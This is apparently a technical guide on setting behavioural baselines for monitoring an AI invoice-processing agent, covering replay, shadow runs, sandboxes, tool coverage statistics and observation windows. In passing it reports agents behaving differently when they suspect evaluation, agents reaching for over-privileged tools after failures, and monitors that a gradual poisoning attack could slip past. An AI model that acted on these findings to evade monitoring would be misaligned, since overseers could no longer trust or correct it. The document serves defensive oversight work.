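Privacy measures can distort a replay as well. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details automatically. It also left out conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons. Excluding attachments would remove most of the invoice agent's work. A keyed hash can replace a bank account number in a log, but in a replayed invoice it would fail the bank's format check and cause errors that production doesn't have. The company should instead use invented numbers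 in the right format, and keep the same number for each supplier.

In a **shadow run**, the agent reads today's invoices while clerks or an older system do the real work. The gateway intercepts each write and returns a false success response. The trace is realistic up to the first write. After that, the agent may look up a payment it just tried to schedule, find nothing and try again. If a clerk has already posted the invoice, the agent may mistake it for a duplicate. Reading can also do harm. Opening an email may mark it as read, so that a clerk overlooks it, and the extra queries use up part of the purchase-order database's rate limit.

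**Sandboxes.** In a sandbox, the agent's actions change data, but only in a copy of the service. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Every run of a task starts from the same snapshot, and comparing the data before and after shows each record the agent added, changed or deleted. This catches unintended changes, so it is a useful supplement to the log.

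The replicas are designed to match the real services only for the requests that the benchmark's tasks need, and they leave out effects such as notifications. This is reasonable for a benchmark but a weakness for a baseline, because a replica may give the wrong answer to an unusual request, which is the kind the baseline is meant to detect. Stubbed tools, which return a fixed response to each request, are simpler still. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on agents that run networks and computer systems, recommends them for offline evaluation. But a tool that always gives the same answer at the same speed can't show how the agent handles a slow or failing one.

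*Agent-Diff* also chooses operations for its tasks with equal probability, to cover as many as possible, and about a quarter of the tasks involve deleting something. This is a sensible way to exercise rare tools, but it would give a badly misleading estimate of how often an agent deletes things in ordinary work.

A leak from a sandbox can be worse than the same mistake in production. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that the models in its four incidents ran without the cyber safeguards included in released versions, as is standard in such tests. The UK AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident with Claude Mythos 5. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened limits on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed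 its test design before resuming. An invoice sandbox should have no working mail server or valid bank key, even if they would make the test more realistic.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a "canary", a trial in which a new version of a system handles perhaps 10% of live work while the current version does the rest. If the new version's results get worse, the system switches back automatically. The paper's reason for the trial is that a change may do well on a curated test set and then fail on the unusual documents real users send.

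Giving the agent a small share of production work builds a baseline slowly. Ten per cent of the company's invoices is 20 a day, so a tool that the agent uses in 0.1% of tasks would come up about once in 50 working days. The company also has to choose the 20 at random. A cautious manager will be tempted to send the agent the simple ones, and the sample would then not match the normal mix of invoices.

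**Human approval.** If a clerk must approve the agent's actions, the agent can work on every real invoice with the real tools, and the clerk can still stop a wrong payment. The wait for approval is the main distortion, so the log should record both when the agent proposed a payment and when the clerk approved it. The log should also keep refused actions because they show how the agent behaves, even though a refusal ends the trace early or changes what the agent does next.

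This protects the company only if the clerk reads what the agent proposes. Tier 1 would require about 1,200 approvals a day, and few people would check them all properly. Asking for approval only when the agent writes something would reduce that to about 400, mostly postings and payments.

Live work with approval looks like the best source for the invoice agent's baseline, since it gives the agent real conditions at full volume. The company should first replay a few thousand past invoices in a sandbox, where an agent with dangerous habits can't do any damage. A company that can't spare a clerk to approve the agent's actions could use a shadow run instead, but it should trust little of what the agent does after its first write.

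### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, and operators may struggle to notice. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from the institute's pre-deployment testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

An agent is unlikely to mistake ordinary work for a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. An invoice for exactly 100.00 from "Test Supplier Ltd" would presumably be another such cue.

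An agent's suspicion that it is being tested may not matter much by itself. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing did make a difference, and correct and wrong descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. Testers should therefore give the invoice agent its production instructions unchanged, with no preamble about a test. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were, while these evaluations made them look worse, so testers can't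 assume that a test will underestimate how well an agent will perform.

### Measure the mismatch and correct it

Once the company has a test load, it can compare the mix of invoices with production. If the agent isn't live yet, the company can take the production figures from the clerks' records for past months. Suppose the test load contains too many difficult invoices, and the company is also trying out a ninth tool, which puts a payment on hold and is available only in the test environment.

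| Type of invoice | Share of production | Share of test load | Tasks in which the agent uses the hold tool | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 60% | 2% | 1.33 |
| Disputed | 15% | 30% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Foreign | 5% | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |

The total variation distance measures how far apart the two mixes are. It is half the sum of the differences between the shares, ignoring their signs:

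½ × (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.20

The distance is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no type in common. A value of 0.20 means that testers would have to replace 20 of every 100 test invoices with invoices of another type to match production. Small values mean little, because even a random sample of 200 production invoices would typically have a distance of about 0.03. The distance also depends on how invoices are divided into types. With only one type, it would be 0 for any load, so the types should separate tasks that the agent handles differently.

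The test load overstates how often the agent will use the hold tool:

- Test load: 0.60 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% + 0.10 × 10% = 8.2%
- Production: 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.05 × 10% = 5.1%

At 200 invoices a day, the operators would expect about 16 holds, but production would have about 10. If a fault later raised the number to 16, they would think that was normal.

Reweighting the results corrects this without another test. Each test task gets a weight equal to its type's share of production divided by its share of the test load, so a routine invoice counts as 0.80 ÷ 0.60, or 1.33 invoices. In 1,000 test tasks, the agent would use the hold tool for 12 routine invoices, 60 disputed ones and 10 foreign ones, 82 in all. After weighting, these count as 16, 30 and 5, for a total of 51, or 5.1% of tasks.

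The lopsided load gives a more precise estimate here because most holds concern disputed invoices, and the test load has twice as many of those as a representative one would. After reweighting, the standard error is about 0.59 percentage points, against 0.66 for 1,000 tasks in the production mix. A company can therefore include extra difficult invoices on purpose, provided it records each task's type and applies the weights.

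But reweighting can't correct for a type that is missing from the test load. If the load had no foreign invoices, there would be no traces to reweight. Routine and disputed invoices would account for holds in 4.6% of all production tasks. Foreign invoices make up 5% of production tasks, so they could add between 0 and 5 percentage points, and the company would know only that the overall rate lies between 4.6% and 9.6%. Scaling up the other two types gives 4.8%, but this assumes that the agent treats foreign invoices like domestic ones.

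A type with very few tasks is almost as bad. If there were only three foreign invoices in 1,000, each would count as nearly 17, and one odd invoice could distort the whole estimate.

The same problem prevents a company from reweighting an old agent's logs to predict what a new agent will do. Reweighting works only if the old agent sometimes took the actions that the new one will take. As *The Replay Gap* points out, a language model's actions are unbounded text, so the old agent had almost no chance of producing most of them. The company therefore has to run the new agent to find out what it does.

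Reweighting by type also assumes that the agent handles a disputed invoice the same way in the test as in production. If the test suppliers were unusually patient, or the bank portal never rejected a request, the 20% in the table is wrong, and reweighting won't correct it. In OpenAI's replays, the largest errors came from the test environment rather than the mix of conversations. A company that has matched its test mix to production should next check whether its test tools behave like the real ones.

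## Check that every declared tool and data source has been exercised

A test load that matches production will use some tools rarely or not at all. If the invoice agent works through 1,000 invoices in their true mix, its operators should expect about five refunds, one change of bank details and, unless the invoices include a month-end, no accruals. The operators therefore have to check each inventory entry against the log and decide what to do about each tool or data source that the agent rarely or never used.

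### What goes wrong when a tool is missing

Suppose the operators compute a baseline from a log with no changes to bank details, and a month later the agent changes a supplier's account number. The monitor has no earlier calls to compare this one with. If it flags every unfamiliar tool, the first legitimate change will trigger a false alarm, but if it accepts every declared tool, it will also accept a fraudulent change.

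*Baseline Configuration*, the guide to Scope Drift Monitor, a program that watches agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, takes the first approach. A script lists the connectors, sites, tables and APIs that an agent used over a chosen period, seven days in the guide's example. The program then reports a violation for every resource the agent uses that is not on the list. In seven days, five of them working days, the invoice agent handles 1,000 tasks, and there is a 37% chance that none involves a change of bank details. The guide also tells reviewers to remove "one-time access" from the list. There is a further 37% chance that the week contains exactly one change, so a reviewer who followed this advice mechanically would leave the bank-details tool off the list about three times in four.

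The resulting false alarms would be rare and easy for a clerk to check. But in Scope Drift Monitor, approving a request to widen an agent's scope adds the resource to the list, and later access to it raises no violation. If the clerk approved the first alarm, the monitor would therefore stop flagging changes of bank details altogether, on the evidence of a single call.

Agents concentrate their work on a few tools. *GenericAgent* (2026) found that one tool accounted for 50.4% of the calls made by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the top four for 92%, although the program offers dozens. The rarely used tools are often the consequential ones, because companies don't often delete records or change where their money goes. But a frequently used tool can be consequential too. The invoice agent schedules a payment for nearly every invoice and could do more damage that way than with the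 accrual tool, whose entries an accountant can reverse. Operators should rank the gaps by whether anyone can undo the tool's effects, which the inventory already records.

A test period with few failures can also miss powerful tools that the agent would use when something goes wrong. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents in eight domains on tasks where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Agents commonly chose the more powerful one, and did so more often after a temporary failure. For example, if the invoice agent's matching tool timed out, the agent might compare the figures in its much more powerful Python interpreter.

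### Removing the tool, or writing a rule for it

If the agent never uses a tool, the company is often right to remove it, because then nobody can misuse it or has to observe it. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), the identities in one vendor's analysis of cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them, and quotes OpenAI's advice to "enable only the connectors needed for the current task".

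But operators can't tell from the log alone which tools the company can do without. The accrual tool may sit idle for three weeks and then be essential for two days. A tool may also go unused because of the model. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, offered 158 tools to five models. Two of the tools were never called, although people had checked them and found them usable. The paper suggests that the models may have avoided these tools because the tasks involved were complicated. So before removing a tool, the operators should ask its owner whether there is work for it to do.

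*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for judging restrictions by their false denials and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. It also distinguishes several levels of restriction, including which tools an agent can see, which arguments those tools accept and how much data they return. A company can therefore keep the payment tool but limit how much the agent can pay.

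*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, showing high-risk tools to the agent only when the task requires them and someone has authorised their use. The invoice agent would then see the bank-details tool in perhaps one task in a thousand. This removes most opportunities for misuse, but a convincing forged request would also make the tool appear. The operators would still need a way to judge the resulting call.

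**Rules written by hand.** The Cloud Security Alliance's April 2026 paper, which doubted that behaviour analytics suits agents, proposes that people specify an agent's limits at deployment. For bank details, the company might write that the agent can make a change only if three conditions hold:

- the mailbox contains a request from an address already in the supplier register
- a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number that was in the register before the request arrived
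- no payment goes to the new account for two days

This rule needs no observations, so it works from the first day. It is probably also better than a baseline at catching fraud, because a careful thief would imitate past changes of bank details but would have trouble intercepting a phone call to the supplier. For the rarest and most dangerous tools, I think a rule should come before a baseline.

A rule covers only what its author thought of, and somebody has to count the agent's usual changes before a rule can allow two a week and block twenty. Rules are also software and may not work. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the code around the model in agent software, specifically the branches that depend on the model's output. Developers' tests exercised every outcome for only 63 of the 165 branches that handle tool actions (38%), and this was the best-tested category. The company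 should therefore give the agent at least one task that breaks each rule and check that the rule stops the agent.

These alternatives change the first of the two rules proposed at the start. Coverage of declared tools and data sources is still the minimum, but observation is only one way to achieve it. A baseline is finished only when every entry has enough observations to describe its normal use, has a tested rule, or has been removed.

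### How many tasks it takes to see a rare tool

If the agent uses a tool in a share *p* of tasks, the chance that *n* tasks contain no use of it is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the bank-details tool, *p* is 0.001, so the chance of missing it in 1,000 tasks is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the operators need to run enough tasks, *n*, that (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. The smallest such *n* is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

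| Tool | Share of tasks | Chance of no use in 1,000 tasks | Tasks for a 95% chance of one use | Tasks for a 95% chance of five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool used once in 100 tasks | 1% | 0.004% | 299 | About 910 |
| Request refund | 0.5% | 0.7% | 598 | About 1,830 |
| Change bank details | 0.1% | 37% | 2,995 | About 9,150 |

It takes more tasks to see several rare tools in use than to see one. If an agent used each of ten tools in 0.1% of tasks, independently of the others, 2,995 tasks would give only a 60% chance of seeing all ten. A 95% chance would take about 5,270 tasks.

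Even five uses give little evidence of what is normal. Suppose a monitor flags the sixth refund if its amount falls outside the range of the first five. If all six amounts come from the same stable pattern, the sixth is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has a one-in-three chance of being the smallest or largest and raising a false alarm. After *k* uses the chance is 2 ÷ (*k* + 1). Bringing it down to 5% takes 39 uses, which for the bank-details tool means 39,000 tasks on average.

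The formula assumes that every task has the same chance of using the tool and that one use doesn't make another more likely. Accruals break the first assumption because mid-month invoices never produce one. Refunds may break the second. If a supplier ships a faulty batch, the agent may request ten refunds in a day, but the operators will have learned about only one incident.

### Estimating what the log has not shown

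The same formula also gives an upper limit on the true rate of a tool that doesn't appear in *n* tasks. The largest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no uses is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tasks without a change of bank details, the operators can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. That limit is three times the actual rate, so they would have no grounds for calling the tool unused. Showing that a tool's rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without a single use.

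The rule of three applies to one named tool. To estimate how often the agent will do something new of any kind, the operators can use the Good-Turing estimate, which is the number of kinds of behaviour seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up yet. *STADS* (2018) applies this estimate to software testing, which it treats as a search for undiscovered species.

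Suppose the operators record the order of tool calls in each of 3,000 tasks and find 140 different sequences, 60 of which occur only once. The chance that the next task shows a new sequence is about 60 ÷ 3,000, or 2%. At 200 tasks a day, a monitor that raised an alarm at each new sequence would produce about four alarms a day even if nothing was wrong.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents after changes, uses a related formula from ecology called Chao1 to estimate how many sequences exist in total. It adds to the number seen so far the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If 20 of the agent's sequences occurred exactly twice, the estimate is:

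140 + 60² ÷ (2 × 20) = 230

By this estimate, the operators have seen 61% of the sequences. The missing 39% would account for only about 2% of tasks, so coverage would be about 98% if measured by task, and the operators should state which measure they report. Coverage by sequence can also fall as they observe more tasks. If the next task has a new sequence, the estimated total rises to 234 and coverage drops to 60%.

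*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the Good-Turing estimate also puts an upper bound on the risk of unseen errors. If no error has appeared so far, the first one would be something new, so it can't be more likely than seeing anything new at all. For the invoice agent, that bound would be 2% per task. But this works only if an error would show up as a new sequence, and a payment of the wrong amount might not. It also assumes that future tasks come from the same source as past ones, which isn't true when an attacker chooses the task. The estimate is therefore almost no help in predicting attacks, though it is useful for predicting false alarms.

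### Driving rare tools with synthetic tasks

The company can write tasks that need the bank-details tool and run them in its sandbox instead of waiting for 9,150 invoices. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) tests a way to generate and run such tasks automatically. For each tool that an agent may call, a language model writes a request that needs the tool but doesn't name it. The test software runs the request and accepts it only if the trace shows the right agent calling the right tool. Otherwise, the software gives the model the result and the model tries again, up to five attempts in all.

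Leaving out the tool's name is important because an instruction like "Use the bank-details tool for supplier 4471" would show only that the agent follows orders. A message like "We have moved to a new bank, please see the attached letter" shows whether the agent recognises the situation and what it checks first.

The method exercised 45 of 65 agent-tool links in ten workflows, or 69%. The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75, a similar share. One workflow accounted for 11 of the 20 misses, many of them involving entries that the configuration listed as tools but the test software could not call as tools. Most of the other misses involved tools that were reachable only through two hand-offs or that overlapped with another agent's speciality. In the four simplest workflows, where every tool was at most one hand-off away, the method exercised all seven links. The invoice agent works alone, so its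 operators should have little trouble exercising its tools. The results come from a single run with GPT-4.1-mini, and a current model would probably write better requests.

Other projects use similar methods to produce training data and benchmarks. *TOUCAN* (2025) gives a model the description of a tool server and prompts it to write a realistic task for one particular tool. *Tool-Genesis* (2026) takes tests from recorded tool calls first and generates more from the tool's specification only when the recordings don't cover the tool well enough. *WEFT* (2026) lists the tools its tasks have left out and uses the list to guide the next batch. Starting with recordings, as *Tool-Genesis* does, works well for a baseline because recorded requests are more realistic than invented ones.

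The company has such recordings. Its clerks handle one request to change bank details every five working days, which comes to about 50 in the past year. If the operators replayed these in the sandbox, with invented account numbers in the right format, they would get more than the 39 uses they need for a rough range.

Synthetic tasks can't show how often the agent needs a tool. If operators added 40 synthetic bank changes to a log of 3,000 real tasks, three of which were bank changes, the apparent rate would rise from 0.1% to 1.4%, and a thief could make several changes a day without attracting attention. Operators should label synthetic tasks in the log and calculate the baseline rates from real tasks alone.

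Repeating one task doesn't replace a variety of tasks either. Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) recommends a fixed set of requests, each with a list of the tools the agent should call. The tester runs each request eight times and passes the agent if it chooses correctly in, say, 85% of runs, which means at least seven of the eight. This is a good check on consistency, though an agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time would still fail about one in five of these eight-run tests. For a baseline, eight runs of the same bank change still cover only one task. Red Hat also warns that such requests quickly go out of date if the agent's tools change every week.

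Testers can also aim synthetic tasks at forbidden actions. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a program that reads what an agent is supposed to do, generates requests at the edges of that scope and compares the results with a baseline from the agent's traces. Kahani and Bagherzadeh tried to tempt agents into calling tools that their configuration ruled out, and succeeded for 23 of 248 combinations of agent and tool. Under their definition of coverage, the absence of a forbidden call counts only if the trace shows that the agent was tempted and refused, or that something blocked the call. The same standard suits tools that the company has disabled.

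### Why calling every tool is only a minimum

Once every tool has appeared in the log, the operators can count finer things. The number of items grows quickly, as it does for the invoice agent if each tool takes three arguments and can fail in four ways:

| Level | What counts as one item | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A tool the agent has called | 8 |
| Data sources | A source the agent has read, or written to | 5 |
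| Arguments | The low or high end of one argument's range | 48 |
| Error paths | One tool failing in one way | 32 |
| Ordered pairs | One tool followed by another, or by itself | 64 |
| Sequences of three | Three calls in a row | 512 |

Bhardwaj acknowledges that counting tools ignores how the agent uses them, and adds a measure of whether the agent has called each tool with extreme values. Suppose the agent has scheduled 900 payments, all between £40 and £18,000. By that count, the payment tool is thoroughly covered, but the baseline is no guide to a payment of £60,000. For data sources, the operators should count reads and writes separately, because the agent may read the supplier register every day but write to it only to change bank details.

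**Error paths** are worth testing because failures can change what the agent does next. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the tools in a small customer-service workflow return either an error message or malformed data. The agents passed the test in both cases because they called the right tool, didn't crash and gave a reply. But an agent sometimes turned the malformed data into plausible-looking content. Given a garbled purchase order, the invoice agent might similarly match an invoice to a total that doesn't exist, and the trace would still show the usual calls in the usual order.

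**Pairs and sequences** of tools soon become too numerous to test in full. An agent with 20 tools has 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 sequences of three. Even with the invoice agent, if refunds and changes of bank details were independent, only one task in 200,000 would include both, and the operators would need to run about 600,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing one. Many combinations also make no sense, such as booking an accrual and then extracting figures from the same invoice, so 100% coverage isn't a sensible goal. The operators can pick the few sequences that would do serious harm and write rules for them. For the rest, they can use the Good-Turing estimate to predict how often new sequences will appear.

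In software testing, coverage usually means the share of a program's code that the tests run. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and measured how many planted faults each set caught. Among sets of the same size, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the share of faults caught. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding the parts of a program that need more tests, but a poor target. This evidence applies to agents only by analogy, because an agent, unlike a line of code, may not do the same thing each time it runs on the same data.

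They also tried stricter kinds of coverage. The strictest requires testing every combination of the conditions in a decision, so a decision with five conditions needs 32 tests. It predicted the number of faults caught no better than the simpler kinds did. If the same is true of agents, covering pairs or triples of tools instead of single tools may help less than the extra work suggests. Sequences may be an exception for the invoice agent, because its most obvious fraud consists of ordinary calls in a suspicious order.

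Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) dispute the 2014 method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, although Holmes is an author of both papers. They argue that comparing random sets of a fixed size produces misleadingly low correlations. Using 231 real faults, they found that tests chosen for coverage caught more faults than the same number chosen at random. But a test set lost much of its ability to catch faults when they cut it down to the few tests needed to keep its coverage. For a baseline, these findings are a reason to look for tools that haven't been exercised and to call each tool more than once.

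*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found a correlation of 0.11 between the share of lines a test suite covered and the share of planted faults it caught. Nearly all the suites had coverage close to 100%, so coverage could hardly distinguish good suites from bad ones. Coverage will have the same limitation for an agent with twelve declared tools and data sources once the agent has used all twelve.

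*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) analysed 101,123 tests from 11 models. Coverage was informative when the original code was correct and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes, but unreliable when the code might already contain the bug. These tests are the closest parallel to a baseline, which also records present behaviour to catch later changes. If the invoice agent is already overpaying a supplier, covering every tool will record the overpayments more completely but won't show that they are wrong.

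### The coverage table for the invoice agent

Suppose the company has observed the agent on 1,000 tasks in the middle of a month, with a clerk approving its writes. The company requires at least five uses of each declared tool and data source, which is a low threshold. For any that falls short, it chooses whether to wait, run synthetic tasks, use a rule or disable it.

| Entry | Uses | What is missing | Decision |
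|---|---|---|---|
| Extract figures | 1,000 | Anything outside its three usual parts | Write a rule: alarm at any such action |
| Match to purchase order | 950 | Nothing at this level | None |
| Post invoice | 940 | Nothing at this level | None |
| Schedule payment | 900 | A rejection by the bank portal | Drive with synthetic tasks that include rejections |
| Email supplier | 120 | Any email with an attachment | Disable attachments |
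| Request refund | 4 | One more use | Wait |
| Change bank details | 0 | Everything | Write a rule, then drive with past requests |
| Book accruals | 0 | Everything | Wait for month-end, with a clerk approving each one |
| Invoice mailbox | 1,000 reads | Nothing at this level | None |
| Purchase-order database | 960 reads | Nothing at this level | None |
| Supplier register | 60 reads, no writes | Writes | Drive with the same past requests |
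| Contract archive | 130 reads | Nothing at this level | None |

Nine of the twelve entries have been used at least five times, so coverage is 75%. It falls to 67% if the company counts the supplier register as covered only once the agent has written to it. Measured by call volume, coverage looks almost complete, because only four of about 6,000 calls, all refund requests, involve an under-observed tool.

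Waiting is right for refunds because the next 1,000 tasks have a 99.3% chance of including at least one refund. The company could disable attachments because the tool's owner confirmed that suppliers never need them, and a synthetic task that asks for an attachment should now leave a blocked attempt in the trace.

Accruals are harder to test early. A realistic simulation would need a month's worth of deliveries and take more work than waiting for the actual month-end. The company can wait because an accountant can reverse a bad accrual. But the baseline isn't complete until the log includes a month-end, even if the agent has processed thousands of invoices by then.

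## Choose how long to observe, according to autonomy

The invoice agent's baseline has to include several changes of bank details and at least one month-end, and the operators can't hurry either. They could keep observing until the coverage table is full, but the company will want to know in advance how long a clerk must keep approving payments. According to the rule proposed at the start, the observation window should lengthen with the agent's autonomy. To apply it, the operators need a starting length and a reason to extend it.

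### Published windows

The usual observation period is two to four weeks. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends recording over that period how many reasoning steps an agent takes, how often it picks each tool and how often it passes a case to a person. The aim is to notice slow changes, such as a gradual rise in escalations, that never cross a fixed threshold. Four weeks is long enough to measure common behaviour. In that time the invoice agent would complete 4,000 tasks, enough to estimate how often it reads the contract archive (13% of tasks) to within about one percentage point.

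Sharif's draft requires two baselines for each agent, and recommends using 24 hours of data for one and 90 days for the other. The 24-hour baseline is for scoring events as they happen. The 90-day baseline is a defence against poisoning, in which an attacker changes the agent's behaviour so gradually that each change becomes part of the baseline. If an attacker makes the agent read 2% more supplier data every day, each day looks normal compared with the day before. After 90 days, though, the agent is reading nearly six times as much as at the start and about twice its average for the period. The two baselines then differ, which the draft treats as a warning sign. A slower attack could still go undetected, because a rise of 0.3% a day would leave the agent only 14% above its 90-day average.

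Some operators count runs instead of days. StepSecurity sells software that monitors the network connections of build pipelines, the automated jobs that compile and test programs. In its *Baseline*, a job becomes "stable" once its list of destinations has not changed for 100 runs, and "unstable" if the list has changed in the last 50 runs. Customers can also set the threshold in days.

A build job usually follows the same script every time, so 100 runs in a row with nothing new are decent evidence that the list is complete. They are weaker evidence for an agent. After 3,000 tasks, the invoice agent still had about a 2% chance of producing a new sequence of tool calls in each task. If that rate held, the operators would see 100 consecutive tasks without a new sequence after about 330 tasks on average. They could declare the agent stable in under two days while it was still producing four new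 sequences a day.

tianpan.co's *Shadow to Autopilot* (2026), a post on a personal blog, rejects a fixed number of days. It recommends continuing a shadow run until the operators have seen how the system behaves on every meaningful kind of input, which may take days for frequent requests and weeks for rare types of transaction. A separate post by tianpan.co (2026) gives an example of a rule for granting more autonomy. The agent must keep its error rate on write operations below 0.5%, and people must override it less than 3% of the time, over 500 operations or 30 days, whichever comes later. The last condition is a good one. A busy agent can't qualify in an afternoon, and a quiet one can't qualify after a month with a dozen tasks.

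For the invoice agent, with 200 tasks per working day, the windows compare as follows:

| Window | Tasks | Chance of no change of bank details | Chance of at least five changes | Month-ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks | 100 | 90% | Practically none | Rarely any |
| 24 hours | 200 | 82% | Practically none | Rarely any |
| Two weeks | 2,000 | 14% | 5% | None or one |
| Four weeks | 4,000 | 2% | 37% | Usually one |
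| 90 days | About 12,800 | Practically none | Over 99% | Usually three |

Only the 90-day window would reliably meet the company's threshold of five uses, and Sharif chose its length for a different reason.

### Waiting times that depend on the tier

None of these windows depends on how much the agent may do without approval. The Cloud Security Alliance's draft Agentic Profile, the source of the four tiers, varies only the frequency of review: at least once a year at Tier 2, once a quarter at Tier 3 and once a month at Tier 4.

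The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) comes closest to an observation window that lengthens with autonomy. It has four levels of its own, named after job titles. An Intern can only read and report. A Junior needs approval for every action, which makes it the equivalent of Tier 1. A Senior acts within set limits and tells people afterwards, and a Principal works independently within an approved domain. An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior before promotion to the next level. The framework also requires a behavioural baseline, but it doesn't tie the baseline's length to the level.

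The waits would work fairly well as observation windows for the invoice agent. In eight weeks it processes 8,000 invoices, and there is a 90% chance that at least five involve a change of bank details. But an agent with 20 tasks a day would process only 800 in the same eight weeks, and there is a 45% chance that none would involve such a change.

To become a Senior, an agent must also have had more than 95% of its recommendations accepted. This condition has a similar weakness, since changes of bank details are so rare that the agent could get every one wrong and still pass. The Alliance describes a healthcare IT team that followed the schedule, with two weeks of reading and four of recommendations, and approved more than 95% of the recommendations unchanged. This suggests that the schedule is practical, but without a count of the recommendations, or of the rare ones among them, it doesn't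 show that six weeks was long enough.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a system that uses the same window for every tier. Software gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions. An agent earns more permissions by keeping a high score over the whole window, and loses them at once if its safety score falls below a set floor. The invoice agent makes about 1,200 calls a day, so 50 actions would be twenty minutes' work on eight invoices. That is a sensible period for noticing that an agent has started to misbehave, but it is far too short for deciding to trust the agent with more, because about 99% of such windows would contain no change of bank details.

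No published experiment seems to have compared baselines from windows of different lengths at different tiers. The rule therefore rests on argument.

### Why more autonomy calls for more evidence

The best argument is that the clerk can catch harmful actions the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of harmful actions and the clerk catches 90% of the rest, so only 2% get through. If the company stops asking the clerk for approval, 20% get through, and the monitor would have to catch 98% to keep the figure at 2%.

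More observations can provide part of that improvement by letting the operators set tighter limits without more false alarms. But they won't expose a thief who closely imitates a normal refund, so removing the clerk is also a reason to write rules and cap refund amounts.

Companies also tend to give more autonomous agents longer tasks. An agent completes fewer of these in a day, and each one is harder to describe. The invoice agent makes about six calls per task and has a 2% chance of making them in a new order. If a task took 60 calls and each stretch of six had the same 2% chance of containing something new, the chance for the whole task would be 18%. This difference depends on the work rather than the tier, since the invoice agent would process the same invoices at Tier 4 as at Tier 1.

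Agents with more autonomy can often take a wider range of actions. In AWS's design, an agent in the lowest tier sees two tools and can only read and list. Two tools allow four different pairs of consecutive calls, and eight tools allow 64, so operators have many more sequences to learn after a promotion that reveals six more tools. The invoice agent has all eight tools from the start, and a promotion only removes approval steps.

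Memory is another reason, though probably a weaker one. An agent that works alone for months accumulates notes that perhaps nobody has checked. If most suppliers send one invoice a month, the invoice agent needs at least a month to collect notes on most of them. A baseline that ends sooner describes an agent with fewer notes than the one the company will rely on.

These arguments support asking for more evidence at higher tiers, but the number of days needed to collect it depends largely on how busy the agent is.

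### Calculating the window

The operators can calculate three times and use the longest:

- the number of tasks required, divided by the number of tasks per day
- enough whole business cycles
- several times the length of the longest task

Dividing the task counts worked out for rare tools by the agent's daily volume gives the number of days needed. At 200 tasks a day, the invoice agent takes 3 working days to complete the 598 tasks that give a 95% chance of at least one refund, and 15 to complete the 2,995 that give the same chance of at least one change of bank details. For at least five changes, it needs about 9,150 tasks, which take 46 working days, or just over nine weeks.

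**Business cycles.** AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends collecting production data over a representative period and using it to describe seasonal trends. For an accounts department, the main cycle is the month. With ten times as many invoices, the 46 days would shrink to five, but five days could miss month-end.

The operators also need to observe more than one month-end. The agent may book 300 accruals at a single month-end, but the total for the month is only one observation. After three month-ends, there is a 50% chance that the next total will fall outside the range of those three, even if nothing has changed. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 39 month-ends, more than three years. So the operators should watch two or three month-ends to learn how the agent does the work, and ask an accountant to set limits on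 the totals. The year-end close happens too rarely even for that, so a clerk should probably approve its entries every time.

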